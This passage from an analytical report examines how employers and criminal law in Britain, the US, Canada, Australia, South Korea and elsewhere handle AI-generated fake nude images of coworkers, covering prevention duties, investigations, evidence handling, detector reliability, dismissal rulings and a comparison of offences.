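Regulators have written little about what these duties require for AI-made images. The EHRC's guidance *Sexual harassment and harassment at work* (2020, last updated September 2024) gives the example of a man who pastes a colleague's face onto a pornographic image and sends it to other colleagues, who ridicule her. The EHRC treats this as sexual harassment even though he had no sexual motive. The example does not depend on how he made the image, so it applies equally to AI-made images.

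In 2026 the EHRC consulted on a draft update of the guidance that referred to AI-generated imagery. CIPD responded that July that it was unclear what the EHRC planned to add, and asked for a full case study on deepfakes. It also pointed out that the new examples covered online harassment by outsiders but not by colleagues on Teams, Slack or WhatsApp. When the stronger duty took effect on 30 October, the government was still promising more specific guidance "in due course". Employers therefore have to work out most of the detail themselves.

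An employer's cheapest first step is a policy. Many policies ban "displaying" or "circulating" offensive pictures, which would not cover the first stage of the example, and a man accused under such a rule can argue that the picture isn't really of his colleague. A clearer rule would forbid workers to make, request, keep or share a sexual or nude image of anyone they know through work without that person's consent, whether or not the image looks real. It should also cover sexualised edits in which the person is still clothed. Employers should explicitly instruct managers to pass on reports, because a policy is of little use if a sergeant doesn't pass on a complaint, as happened in Whatcom County.

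The EHRC's existing guidance warns that employers are unlikely to comply with the preventive duty without a risk assessment, according to *UK Harassment Law Is Changing in Three Months* (Adom and Oyekanmi, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that research commissioned by the EHRC in 2026 identified hierarchical structures, male-dominated workforces, precarious contracts and poor relationships with supervisors as risk factors. When assessing the risk of fake images, employers should also consider how publicly visible their staff are. A broadcaster, council or football club could list the staff whose faces are well known, decide who will report fakes to platforms, and arrange for somebody else to read the messages that viewers or fans send them. With such a plan, Friedrichs's station could have given her a better answer than the one she says she received.

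Employers should also reconsider which staff photographs they publish. A company can check whether each public portrait serves a purpose, let workers decline, and delete the pictures of people who have left. These measures leave fewer pictures that strangers can easily find, but they do much less to stop colleagues. The worker in the example took the portrait from a staff directory, and he could have photographed her across the office instead. Lowering the resolution also gives little protection, because the software needs only a recognisable face. It would be unreasonable to expect an employer to remove every portrait, particularly where clients need to know whom they are dealing with, but publishing one against a worker's wishes is harder to justify than it was ten years ago.

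An employer has the most control over the AI tools that it supplies. It can switch off image editing for staff who do not need it and choose a product that blocks requests to undress real people. It can also log who made each request and what the tool returned. If a request for a nude triggers an alert, a small number of trained people should review it. The employer should tell staff that it keeps logs and should protect them, because they may contain the image that the worker depicted wants nobody to see. Logging also creates a legal risk for an employer that never looks at the results. An employer whose system flagged ten attempts to undress the same colleague would struggle to show that it could not have known about them.

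These restrictions do not stop a worker from using a nudification tool on a personal phone. They are still worth having because they cost little, and because a company would find it very hard to explain to a tribunal why its own software made such an image.

### Whether policies and training work

The evidence that standard programmes reduce harassment is weak. In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev analysed data from 805 American companies over 32 years. They could not measure harassment directly, so they tracked the share of managers who were women, reasoning that harassed women often leave and that an effective programme should help a firm keep them. That share rose after companies began training managers to notice trouble and intervene. It fell after companies introduced either formal grievance procedures or training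 for all employees that listed forbidden behaviour.

The measure is indirect, and the companies chose when to start a programme. Some may have introduced a grievance procedure because women were already leaving. Still, the results are uncomfortable for lawmakers, because preventive laws most often require general training and complaint procedures. Shereen Bingham and Lisa Scherer (2001) also found signs of a backlash when they evaluated a programme at an American university. Men who had taken part were less likely than other groups to recognise coercive harassment, less willing to report it and more likely to blame the victim.

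Training bystanders to intervene looks more promising. According to Adom and Oyekanmi, it was among the approaches with the strongest evidence in the EHRC's 2026 rapid review of existing studies. Much of that evidence comes from education rather than employment. In *RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence* (2017), Ann Coker and colleagues randomly assigned 26 Kentucky high schools either to receive a bystander programme or to wait for it. By the third and fourth years, the rate at which students reported committing sexual violence was about a fifth lower in the schools with the programme. Teenagers at school differ from adults at work, and the study did not test whether anyone would speak up about a fake image.

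Bystander training nevertheless fits the second stage of the example unusually well, because only the two coworkers the man has just shown the picture to can stop him before he posts it. A worker who has practised saying "delete that" and knows where to report the picture is more useful at this point than a policy on the company's website.

The EHRC's review found that policies alone are unlikely to reduce harassment and that those adopted mainly to protect an organisation's reputation often fail, according to the summary in HRreview's *Low harassment reporting may hide workplace misconduct, employers warned*. The review recommends at least two ways to report, one of them outside the organisation, which would help a worker whose manager has seen the picture and laughed.

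An anonymous staff survey would be a better measure of an employer's success at preventing harassment than the number of complaints. In 2018 research by the EHRC, cited in slides by its lawyer Armstrong (2025), half of respondents had not reported their experience of sexual harassment, and employers had taken no action in half of the reported cases. Complaints may also rise after an employer improves, because more victims expect it to act.

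### The objection about private life

An employer that must take every reasonable step has an incentive to watch its staff. It might scan their messages, follow their personal accounts or demand to inspect their phones, and a cautious lawyer could advise that each of these would help its defence at a tribunal. Fake images strengthen that incentive because they are usually made at home. Workers who have never harassed anyone would lose privacy, and the gain in safety is uncertain.

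The British government has answered part of this objection. It says in its factsheets that the rule on outsiders would not require employers to "police all customers' private conversations" or to anticipate what is wholly unforeseeable. It also says that tribunals must weigh freedom of expression when they decide whether conduct is harassment. C190 similarly limits an employer's obligations according to its degree of control, and an employer has very little control over a worker's laptop at home.

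Privacy law also limits the preventive steps an employer may take, and a step that breaks the law does not count as reasonable. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he had been warned of the monitoring or whether it was proportionate.

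These limits do not settle every case, partly because the British provisions refer to harassment of employees in the course of *their* employment, meaning the victim's employment, not the harasser's. The duty can therefore apply when a man who is at home, off duty and on his own phone sends a fake to a colleague at her desk. Employers cannot treat everything staff do in their own time as irrelevant, and the Ninth Circuit reached much the same conclusion about the Instagram page in *Okonowsky*.

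A better approach is for the policy to cover more conduct than the employer monitors. It can forbid workers to make fake nudes of colleagues anywhere, because the person shown links the image to the workplace. The employer does not have to search for violations at home. It can act when somebody reports an image, and staff will already know from the rule that making one "just for myself" is misconduct. The policy should not cover material without such a link, such as consensual images between partners or legal pornography that an employee watches outside work.

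Whether an employer should scan work chats is a harder question. An employer may reasonably scan a channel it owns if it tells staff first, but software that detects nudity will also flag a breastfeeding photograph or a picture of a rash sent to the company nurse. An employer with no history of problems could reasonably decide that a well-publicised way to report images is enough. Once someone has posted a fake nude in one of its chats, the employer would need a much better reason not to scan.

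## Responding to a complaint

Once an employer has notice that a worker has made or shared a fake nude of a colleague, its liability under American law depends largely on what it does to stop the harassment and keep it from recurring. Courts generally ask whether this corrective action was prompt and reasonably likely to end the harassment. In *Deepfakes in the Workplace*, Kelley and Asghar restate the EEOC's version of the standard as a prompt, impartial and thorough investigation, followed by action that stops the behaviour and prevents a repeat.

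An employer can meet this standard without dismissing anyone, or even establishing who is guilty. In *Swenson v. Potter* (2001), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the Postal Service, which had separated two employees and investigated but had not disciplined the accused man because the evidence was inconclusive.

Courts have not defined "prompt" as a set number of days. An employer can delete a picture from a work chat within the hour and separate two workers the next morning, but a fair investigation may take weeks. The prison in *Okonowsky* took two months just to tell Hellman to stop. According to Jackson Lewis' *From Images to Liability*, a lawsuit against Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania also alleges delay, claiming that officials had reports of students' fake nudes of classmates months before the police became involved.

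In Britain, an employer that responds badly to a complaint can face claims beyond the original harassment, for example if the worker resigns because of the response. South Korean law is more specific and requires an employer to investigate without delay, offer protection such as paid leave where the worker needs it, and ask for her opinion before disciplining the harasser.

### Receiving the report and protecting the worker

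Suppose the worker in the four-stage example has posted the fake in a work chat, and the woman it depicts tells her manager. The manager should write down who saw the picture, where and when, and pass the report to someone with no stake in the outcome. He shouldn't ask her to email him the picture, since that creates more copies.

Sometimes an employer receives the picture without a complaint, perhaps from a client who thinks the employer should know how its staff behave. Mintz's *Deepfakes Face Deep Trouble* warns that an employer that reacts hastily may punish the victim. It might, for example, suspend a woman because she seems to appear in a sex video.

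The depicted worker may not want an investigation, as happened in *Metrolinx v. Amalgamated Transit Union, Local 1587*, which the Court of Appeal for Ontario decided in 2025. Five employees of Metrolinx, a transport agency, claimed in a private WhatsApp group, among other things, that a female colleague had performed sexual favours to advance her career. She received screenshots and reported them to a supervisor in 2019 but declined to make a formal complaint. Metrolinx investigated the following year against her wishes and dismissed all five.

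An arbitrator reinstated the dismissed Metrolinx employees with full back pay, partly because there was no complaint. The courts found his award unreasonable. Hicks Morley's *Employers Have a Statutory Duty to Investigate Claims of Harassment* (2025), written by the firm that represented Metrolinx, explains that Ontario's safety law requires employers to investigate incidents of harassment even when no one complains. The Court of Appeal added that an employer owes this duty to all its employees, and that victims have many legitimate reasons for not complaining.

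The rule protects future victims, but it is hard on a worker who wanted the matter forgotten. American law gives her wishes more weight. In *Torres v. Pisano* (1997), a federal appeals court excused a manager who had honoured a worker's request for confidentiality, but noted that some harassment is too serious for an employer to stay silent. A fake nude in a work chat is probably that serious because other people can see it. An employer can still make the process easier for her by interviewing the people who saw the picture and asking her to give evidence only if necessary.

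While it investigates, the employer has to keep the accused employee away from the complainant. Jackson Lewis suggests changes to reporting lines, remote work and leave. It is usually fairer to apply these measures to the accused, and to keep him on full pay because he has not yet had a chance to respond. If the employer moves the complainant to a worse shift "for her own protection", it has penalized her for complaining, and she may have a retaliation claim.

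Title VII prohibits retaliation against workers who oppose harassment or take part in proceedings about it. Under *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), retaliation covers anything that might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining, so a punitive schedule change can qualify. *Crawford v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2009) extended the protection to witnesses who describe harassment when their employer questions them. Without that rule, the two coworkers who saw the image on the man's phone would have good reason to say they remembered nothing. In Britain, section 27 of the Equality Act prohibits retaliation, which it calls "victimisation", but doesn't protect someone who made a false allegation in bad faith.

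Making a fake sexual image can also be a form of retaliation. If a man makes one of a colleague because she reported unpaid overtime, she may have a claim under the laws that protect such reports, whether or not he also targeted her because of her sex.

### Preserving the image without spreading it

The employer needs evidence of the post, but each copy of the image increases the risk that someone will see or leak it. The employer should suspend automatic deletion in the chat, then have one trained person save the post with its time, sender and the chat's member list. That person can encrypt the file and write a neutral description, such as "realistic image of the complainant, naked, standing". Most people handling the case can work from the description.

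The employer should do this before it tells staff to delete their copies, because deletion may destroy the best evidence of who had the picture. An IT department can also compute a hash, a short code derived from the file, and use it to search company systems for identical copies without anyone opening them. Cropping or resizing the image changes an ordinary hash, so the search will miss edited versions.

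The law usually allows an employer to handle a sexual image when responding to a complaint, if the image shows an adult. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts reasonable, good-faith disclosures to the police, in legal proceedings or to report unlawful content. The exemption would not cover a manager who sends the picture to other managers for their opinions.

Images of minors are far more dangerous to handle, and many employers have staff under 18, such as apprentices and shop assistants. In England and Wales, copying an indecent image of a child counts as making one, and the law covers realistic fakes. Official guidance for schools there tells staff never to copy, share or save such images, and employers would be wise to follow the same rule. American federal law has a narrow defence to a possession charge. It covers someone who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them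 to the police, and lets nobody else see them. An employer that keeps the images in an internal investigation file does not meet those conditions. If the person depicted may be under 18, the employer should stop, restrict access to the device or channel without copying anything, and call the police and a lawyer.

Under European and British data-protection law, the image is personal data about the woman even though the body in it is invented. The employer needs a lawful reason to keep the image, must limit who can see it and must delete it when it is no longer needed. The accused man can ask for the personal data the employer holds about him, but that does not ordinarily entitle him to a copy of the image. If he needs to see it to answer the allegation, the investigator can show it to him under supervision.

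### Stopping circulation and deciding whether to tell staff

The employer can delete the post, block the file and suspend the man's account on its own systems. It cannot delete copies on private phones, so it has to ask people to delete them, and anyone who did not know about the picture will learn of it from the request.

The worry that led the Los Angeles police chief to refuse a notice in *Carranza* would be more justified in a case where only two people had seen the image. An employer can avoid much of the problem by sending the notice only to those who probably saw the image. If it appeared in a chat with 40 members, the employer can tell those 40 not to save, forward or discuss "the image posted on Tuesday afternoon", and to delete any copy once the investigator has what she needs. The notice does not have to name the woman or describe the image.

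If a rumour has spread well beyond its original audience, it makes sense for the employer to send a wider notice, because silence would mainly protect people who are still sharing the picture. The employer should ask the depicted worker first, since she may want a plain statement that the image is fake or may dread one.

An employer can give general training to everyone without drawing attention to a particular image. *In re Lane Cnty*, an Oregon arbitration, describes a public health manager's response after a worker pasted colleagues' faces onto a cartoon video. The manager, Jocelyn Warren, testified that another manager whose face he had used was "almost in tears". Warren ran a training session for the worker's section, using a scenario in which a new employee sees coworkers passing round a phone with a cartoon that mocks someone absent. In a small team, though, everyone will probably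 recognise the incident behind such a scenario, and general training does not include an instruction to delete anything.

### Private phones

The best evidence is often on a phone that the employer does not own. An employer can search its own laptops and chat servers, subject to privacy law, but it generally has no power to seize or unlock a worker's personal phone. It can ask for particular messages, and in some places it can discipline a worker who refuses.

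In the Ontario case, Metrolinx demanded the WhatsApp messages from one member of the group and threatened to discipline him if he refused, according to SHRM's *Ontario Employers Must Examine Harassment Even if Outside Work*. He gave the investigator screenshots. The arbitrator held that the request had breached the collective agreement, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Hicks Morley notes two facts that helped Metrolinx: the man had mentioned the chat himself in his interview, and nobody could assess the comments without their context. The decision supports a request for specific messages but offers little support for a search of the whole phone.

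American rules on workplace investigations vary by state and sector. Many states forbid employers to demand passwords to personal accounts, but California, for example, allows reasonable requests for relevant social media content in a misconduct investigation. Public employers must also follow the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors cannot use statements that police officers made under threat of dismissal. A police department that orders an officer to explain a fake may therefore damage a later prosecution, so it has good reason to consult prosecutors before the interview.

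If the man refuses to show his phone, the investigator can still ask the people he showed the image to. His refusal is weak evidence, since an innocent person may also have private things on his phone.

### Whether the image is real

A harassment complaint seldom depends on whether the image is authentic, so an employer does not need to wait for a forensic report before deleting the picture. Authenticity does affect which crimes or civil wrongs the sharer may have committed. If the picture is genuine, the investigator also has to ask how the sharer got it, because he may have secretly filmed the woman pictured or copied the image from her laptop.

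Whether an image is genuine becomes central when it is evidence against the person it depicts. Diamond, an American employment lawyer writing in HR Dive, imagines a worker who reports a colleague and presents a sexual voicemail and a text with a nude photograph of him. He has harassed her if the messages are genuine, but if she fabricated them, he is the victim and dismissing him would achieve her aim. A harasser could also claim that a genuine photograph he sent is fake.

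Such fabrication still seems uncommon. Diamond had recently handled a case with falsified communications, but said "We're not seeing it a lot yet" (Dunham, 2026, *AI deepfakes are testing HR's ability to spot fake evidence*). Workers have also tried simpler methods. In April 2026 Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for dismissal disputes, rejected transcripts that a worker had changed to suit his account (Tse, 2026, *Aggressive behaviour, fake evidence*). That September the commission upheld an insurance brokerage's dismissal of a worker who had edited a document and filed it in her own case (Human Resources Director, *Fair Work backs employer that fired worker over altered document*).

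People are poor at spotting fakes by eye. iProov, an identity-verification company that sells protection against deepfakes, tested 2,000 British and American consumers in 2025, and only 0.1% classified every image and video correctly. Because this figure counts only perfect scores, it does not show how often people misjudge a single picture. Diamond lists unnatural blinking, mismatched lighting and glitches around the mouth as signs of a fake. These signs can still expose careless work, but their absence is now very little evidence that an image or video is real.

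Detection software is not reliable enough to settle a case. Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on images, audio and video that had circulated in 2024 (*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, 2025). On a standard measure of how well they separate fake from authentic pictures, open-source image detectors scored about 45% lower than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Detectors and image generators have both changed since, so the exact figures are out of date, but good results on familiar test pictures still do not guarantee good results on pictures from real life.

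If fabrication is rare, even a good detector can flag more authentic pictures than fakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 pictures submitted with complaints are fabricated, and that a detector classifies 90% of fakes and 90% of authentic pictures correctly. It would flag four or five fakes and nine or ten authentic pictures, so about two thirds of the flagged complainants would be telling the truth. The detector would have the opposite problem with women who say that a nude of them is fake. If 95% of them are right, most of its "authentic" results would be wrong.

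There is also a practical risk. An investigator who uploads a nude to a free detection website has given it to a stranger.

Ordinary evidence is often better. If the face in a nude matches the staff portrait down to the angle of the head and the reflection in the glasses, somebody almost certainly made it from the portrait. Company logs may show a request to an image editor, and a worker may have a receipt from a nudification tool or an account with one. Diamond told Dunham that when a message is disputed, investigators should check both phones, look for deleted files and hire outside experts if a job is at stake. A message's absence from the alleged sender's phone does not clear him, because he could have deleted it.

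### Fairness to the accused worker

An employee wrongly accused of making a fake nude may lose his job and his reputation. Even if the picture was posted from an account in his name, someone else could have used the account. A witness who saw him with the picture in person is stronger evidence, and so is the original image file on his work laptop, though investigators should check who else could log in to the laptop.

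At a minimum, the investigator should tell the accused employee what he allegedly did and when, hear his answer, and follow up anything that could clear him. In a unionised American workplace, he can ask for a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline. The person who decides the outcome should not be a friend of the accused or the complainant.

How certain an employer must be of an employee's guilt before dismissing them depends on the country. In Britain, under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), the employer must genuinely believe the employee is guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. A tribunal then asks whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses. A dismissal can therefore be fair even if the employee was innocent. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says that if a manager relies on generative AI to judge whether the evidence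 proves misconduct, a tribunal may doubt that the belief was the manager's own.

In Australia, the Fair Work Commission decides for itself whether the misconduct happened, so an employer's reasonable belief is not enough. In one case, the engineering company Stantec dismissed a human-resources manager, Firas Raghib, partly for alleged predatory behaviour towards several women. Neilson reports in *Firing of ‘misogynistic’ HR business partner justified, Fair Work finds* that the Commission considered the hearsay evidence of harassment too "fragile". Raghib still lost his case against the company because he had contacted a complainant and misled the company about a doctored text message.

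Most American private-sector workers have much less protection, since an employer can usually dismiss them for any reason the law does not prohibit. Diamond says an employer that investigates thoroughly and reaches a reasonable conclusion should be protected even if that conclusion is wrong. She also advises employers to warn staff that false complaints can lead to dismissal. That warning needs care, because an allegation may be true even if an investigator cannot prove it, and a worker who sees colleagues disciplined for unproved complaints will keep quiet about her own.

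The employer does not have to wait for a criminal case, because prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than the employer. In Northern Ireland, investigators found 51 images of a police officer's former partner on his phone, including intimate ones similar to a photograph she had received with an anonymous threatening letter. Prosecutors decided not to prosecute, but a misconduct panel dismissed him in a case that also involved other misconduct, as Police Professional's *PSNI officer dismissed after investigation reveals ‘catalogue of corruption’* recounts.

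### Rulings on dismissal

Tribunals have issued few rulings on workers dismissed over AI-made sexual images of colleagues. There are many decisions on the closest comparable cases, which involve real pictures and offensive messages. The Conversation's *Your WhatsApp messages could get you sacked* counts 562 British employment tribunal cases involving WhatsApp messages in 2024, up from 48 in 2018.

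Being off duty is a weak defence if the target is a colleague. The Fair Work Commission's *[2019] FWC 1182* (2019) records that the Sydney train guard Rodney Fussell used Snapchat to send another guard a picture of his penis on a Sunday evening in February 2018. He was at home and used his own phone. The recipient had not wanted the picture. She sent it to several colleagues, and it reached management. Sydney Trains dismissed Fussell, and the Commission found the dismissal was not unfair, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *Train guard sacked for sending explicit image to female colleague*. A British tribunal reached a similar result in *Teggart v TeleTech*. HRreview's *Employee fairly dismissed for vulgar Facebook postings* explains that Teggart wrote about a colleague from his home computer in his own time, and that the comments amounted to harassment under the company's policy.

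Canadian arbitrators look for harm to the employer's legitimate interests, such as its reputation or its ability to manage staff. According to JD Supra's *End of the Line*, one kind of harm can be enough if it is serious, and the employer can rely on what a fair-minded member of the public would think. In the case it describes, an arbitrator upheld Calgary's dismissal of a transit operator who had sexually assaulted a coworker after work. In another Calgary case, an arbitrator upheld the dismissal of a long-serving employee with a clean record who had shown sexual pictures to his supervisor. Fasken's *Showing Penis Pictures to Supervisor Justified Termination of Long Service Employee* (2019) treats that decision as a sign that attitudes had hardened.

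*Metrolinx* supports discipline for private chats that affect the workplace, but the Court of Appeal did not finally approve the five dismissals and sent them to a new arbitrator. Law Times' *Ont. Court of Appeal sends Metrolinx sexual harassment case back to arbitration* reports that the union was disappointed that the court had not dealt with the substance of the dismissals.

Employers also lose these cases, often because of how they handled them. Qube Ports dismissed Robert Smith, a 62-year-old stevedore in Melbourne, in January 2025 over several allegations, including that he had shown people photographs of colleagues in bikinis. In *Robert Smith v Qube Ports Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission accepted that the company had a valid reason but found the dismissal harsh and ordered the company to take him back. The company lost its appeal in 2026 because it had not followed its own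 policy correctly (McNamara, *Reinstatement upheld for employee who called coworker ‘a condescending c-nt’*, 2026). The pictures were real and the women were clothed, so a fake nude would be a much stronger reason for dismissal.

The Commission can uphold a dismissal despite a poor investigation, because it weighs procedure together with the seriousness of what it finds the worker did. According to The Nightly's *Perth office worker sacked for discussing adventurous sex life*, it upheld the dismissal of a Perth office worker for sexual harassment even though the investigation was "shambolic". An employer would be unwise to rely on this outcome, because a poor investigation also produces poor evidence.

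People who received the same image may deserve different penalties. *Tribunal rules on asylum seeker escorts' WhatsApp texts* (McCulloch, 2024) describes two men whom the contractor Mitie dismissed over derogatory and racist messages in one WhatsApp group. One won his unfair dismissal claim and the other lost. In the four-stage example, the maker's conduct is the worst. A coworker who forwards the picture also deserves discipline, but someone who merely belonged to the chat may never have opened it. A coworker who sends it to human resources to report it should face no discipline.

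Dismissal will often be proportionate for a man who made such an image, particularly if he posted it or lied about it. A final warning might be enough if he made one picture, showed it to nobody and confessed, though the woman in it may reasonably refuse to work beside him. An employer that keeps him has to be able to separate them, and should do so without disadvantaging her.

### After the decision

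The complainant needs to know what the employer did to judge whether she is safe at work. Employers often refuse to tell her anything because they consider discipline confidential. Ontario's safety law, however, requires the employer to inform both the complainant and the accused worker in writing of the results of the investigation and any corrective action. In Britain and the European Union, the accused worker's disciplinary record is personal data, so the employer should disclose only what the complainant needs. It can usually tell her that it upheld her complaint, that it has removed the image from its systems, and that he has left or will not work with her. She does not need to know about his medical excuses or earlier warnings.

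The complainant should be free to seek help. Ordering her never to mention the matter to anyone would cut her off from friends, a union or the police, and American labour law protects workers' right to discuss their working conditions with each other.

Finally, the employer has to check that the harassment has stopped. In *Okonowsky*, the prison could have looked at Hellman's page and seen that he was still posting. A manager can speak to the complainant after a week and again after a month or two, asking about new copies of the picture, jokes, colleagues ignoring her and changes to her work. IT staff can repeat the search for the file. If the image reappears, the employer needs a stronger response. An Australian worker who fears that the harassment will continue can ask the Fair Work Commission for an order to stop it without resigning first.

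## Criminal offences of making, sharing and keeping the images

An employer can dismiss an employee for making a fake nude of a colleague even if the employee broke no criminal law. Criminal laws vary by place, and they differ most on images that the maker never shows to anyone. Making such an image is a crime in England, South Korea and Florida, but not under American federal law.

### The acts that are crimes

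Countries that have legislated on synthetic intimate images generally punish sharing them without consent. Fewer punish making them, though Bailie reports that the number is growing.

England and Wales joined that group on 6 February 2026, when the offences in section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect. The government had left the section unimplemented since the previous summer. The law firm Wiggin says in *Non-consensual Intimate Images* that the controversy over Grok prompted ministers to act.

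The Act also makes it a crime to ask another person for such an image, even if nobody ever produces it and wherever in the world that person is. Agreeing to an offer counts as asking. If a worker offers in a group chat to make a fake of the new receptionist and a colleague replies "go on then", the colleague may have committed an offence. A man who asks a nudification app for the picture and gets it has created it himself. If the app refuses, he may have committed no offence at all, because the Act deals with requests to people, and English law does not generally punish attempts at minor offences that only magistrates can hear. His employer could still discipline him.

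South Korea also punishes people who buy, save, possess or watch the images. That could include coworkers who ask to see the picture, though someone who is shown it without asking has not really chosen to watch it. The Netherlands punishes possession too, while Florida does so only if the person intends to promote the image maliciously. The two new English offences do not cover a coworker who only keeps a copy that somebody else made.

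A manager could silence a complaint by threatening to make or share a fake sexual image. In England, when someone is charged with threatening to share an image, prosecutors do not have to prove that it exists. In Texas, the offence covers threats to produce a fake as well as threats to distribute one.

The table shows the longest prison term for each act when the image depicts an adult. Most of the terms come from Bailie's survey, which describes the law in late August 2026.

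| Jurisdiction | Making, without sharing | Sharing | Other acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 6 months | 6 months; 2 years if done to cause distress or for sexual gratification | Asking: 6 months. Threats: 2 years |
| Scotland | Proposed | 5 years for altered photographs | Asking: proposed |
| Northern Ireland | Proposed | Proposed | Asking and threats: proposed |
| US, federal | Not covered | 2 years, if published online | Threats: 18 months |
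| Florida | 5 years | 5 years | Asking, or keeping with intent to promote: 5 years |
| South Korea | 7 years | 7 years | Buying, keeping or watching: 3 years |
| Australia, federal | Not covered | 6 years; 7 if the sharer also made it | |
| New South Wales | 3 years | 3 years | Threats: 3 years |
| Canada | Not covered | 10 years | Some threats: 10 years |
| Ireland | Not covered | 7 years | Threats: 7 years |
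| Netherlands | 1 year | 2 years | Keeping: 1 year |
| EU directive, due June 2027 | Not required | Maximum must be at least 1 year | Threats must be a crime |

The EU directive on violence against women sets a fairly low minimum, and member states may go further, as the Netherlands has. It covers fakes only if somebody makes them accessible to the public and this is likely to cause the person depicted serious harm. For fakes, it also refers to "sexually explicit activities", whereas for authentic images it includes intimate body parts. A country could therefore comply without punishing a man who posts a fake of a colleague simply standing naked.

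### Intent, harm and realism

The English creation offence does not depend on motive. Prosecutors must prove that the man intentionally created the image, that the woman did not consent, and that he did not reasonably believe she did. The court considers any steps he took to find out whether she consented. Believing that she would find the image funny is not a defence, because it is not a belief that she consented. He has a defence if he proves that he had a reasonable excuse, which the Act does not define. The government must review that defence within two years of the offence taking effect.

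Motive affects the penalty for sharing. In England, a person who shares a fake image to humiliate a colleague faces up to two years in prison instead of a maximum of six months. Ireland's offence with a seven-year maximum applies only if the person intended to cause harm or was reckless about causing it.

Under the U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act, the prosecution must show either that the publisher intended harm or that publication caused it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. A man who posted a fake as a joke is therefore guilty if it damaged the woman's mental health, provided the other elements of the offence are present, including that the image does not depict a matter of public concern. A convicted publisher must also pay restitution and forfeit property he used to commit the crime, which could include his phone.

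The laws differ on how realistic the image must look. Under US federal law, a digital forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic picture. English law covers an image that "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film". A fake with a sixth finger would probably meet that test, though a careful viewer could tell it from a real photograph. South Korean law covers edited material that could arouse sexual desire or shame, so a crude composite can be enough. It also covers altered voices.

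English law defines "intimate" fairly widely, and includes a person whose body is covered only by underwear. But someone who edits a genuine photograph commits the creation offence only if the edit adds something intimate, or another person, that the original did not show. Someone who only brightens a nude photograph they were sent does not commit it.

### The four-stage example in three legal systems

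In England, a worker who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home commits a crime even before he shares it. He commits another if he shows it to coworkers, because "sharing" includes showing someone a picture on a phone. Posting it in the work chat is a further act of sharing, and so is posting it publicly.

Canada has no offence that covers the first stage. Its Criminal Code makes it a crime to knowingly publish, distribute, transmit, sell, advertise or make available an intimate image of a person, knowing that the person did not consent or being reckless about whether they did. Showing two colleagues the image on a phone probably counts as making it available, so the crime most likely begins at the second stage.

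The American federal offence requires the use of an online service, so it does not cover the second stage either. Whether it covers the work chat is less clear. A chat platform is very likely an "interactive computer service", but Congress did not define "publish". Telling one other person counts as publishing in defamation law, but sending a message to eight colleagues does not in ordinary speech. If a court adopted the ordinary meaning, the worker would commit the federal crime only when he posted the image for anyone to find. State law may apply earlier, as in Florida, where he is guilty as soon as he generates the image.

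Suppose an employee makes a synthetic sexual image of a colleague but never shares it, and a coworker finds it while borrowing his laptop. In England the coworker can report a crime, but in Canada she can only tell the woman depicted or the employer, which can discipline him under a well-written policy.

Late discovery can prevent prosecution even in England. Prosecutors must bring a charge of creating an image within three years of the offence, and within six months of having enough evidence. Melinda Abbt, the Houston firefighter, did not learn what her colleagues had done until about nine years after it began. The basic English sharing offence has had a shorter limit of six months from the act. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) will give it the same three-year limit as creation, but this had not taken effect by July 2026. The more serious forms of sharing have no time limit.

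### Whether making an image should be a crime by itself

Parliament created an offence of making an intimate image, even without sharing it, although the Law Commission had advised against one in 2022. The Commission doubted that unshared images caused enough harm and expected the offence to be hard to enforce.

Supporters argue that the maker wrongs the woman as soon as he uses her likeness for a sexual purpose that she never agreed to. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Algorithm To Advantage*, praises the English law for recognising that harm begins before anyone shares the image. In an Adelaide court, a young woman told the man who had turned her graduation photograph into pornography that her face and identity "were never yours to take", quoted in Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). He had published the images, but her objection would apply equally if he had kept them to himself.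 Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Brigham and others in which Americans strongly opposed creating such images as well as sharing them.

A second argument is that a man who has the file can send it to the whole company in a moment of anger, or lose the phone it is on. If the law punishes him only after he shares it, the punishment comes too late to prevent damage that nobody can undo.

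The hardest objection to criminalising private deepfakes is that they resemble fantasies. Almost no one thinks the state should punish a man for imagining a colleague naked. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman asked what makes a private deepfake worse, since it too reveals nothing true about her and he may never show it to anyone. Öhman called this problem "the pervert's dilemma". His answer was that such images are part of a wider practice that degrades women, which one cannot see by looking at a single case.

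That answer explains why the practice is bad, but it is a weak reason to imprison one man, who did not create the practice. A more convincing difference is that other people can find an image, copy it and believe it, which they cannot do with a thought. This also explains why the English offence leaves out drawings, which nobody would mistake for a record of her body. This reasoning is weaker for a man who deletes the picture a minute later. The only remaining objection is that he used her likeness without permission, and reasonable people may doubt whether that alone deserves a criminal record. Some victims in the 2023 survey were untroubled by images nobody else had seen, which also suggests that making the images does less harm than sharing them.

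In the United States, these offences also face constitutional objections. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) criticises Congress for passing the federal law without amendment in either chamber despite serious concerns about free speech and due process. Those concerns are about publishing the images. A federal offence of only making them would face a further problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the state may not punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. State supreme courts, including Vermont's in *State v. VanBuren* (2019), have upheld laws against sharing authentic images, but they relied largely on the victim's privacy, and fake images do not reveal private facts.

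When the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it did not rule on images made by altering pictures of real children, because those involve the interests of actual people. The same reasoning could apply to a fake nude of a real adult, though the Court has not considered the question. Satire needs protection under either kind of law. In England, a nude caricature of a minister is not an offence because it does not look like a photograph, but an artist who made a photorealistic version would have to prove a reasonable excuse.

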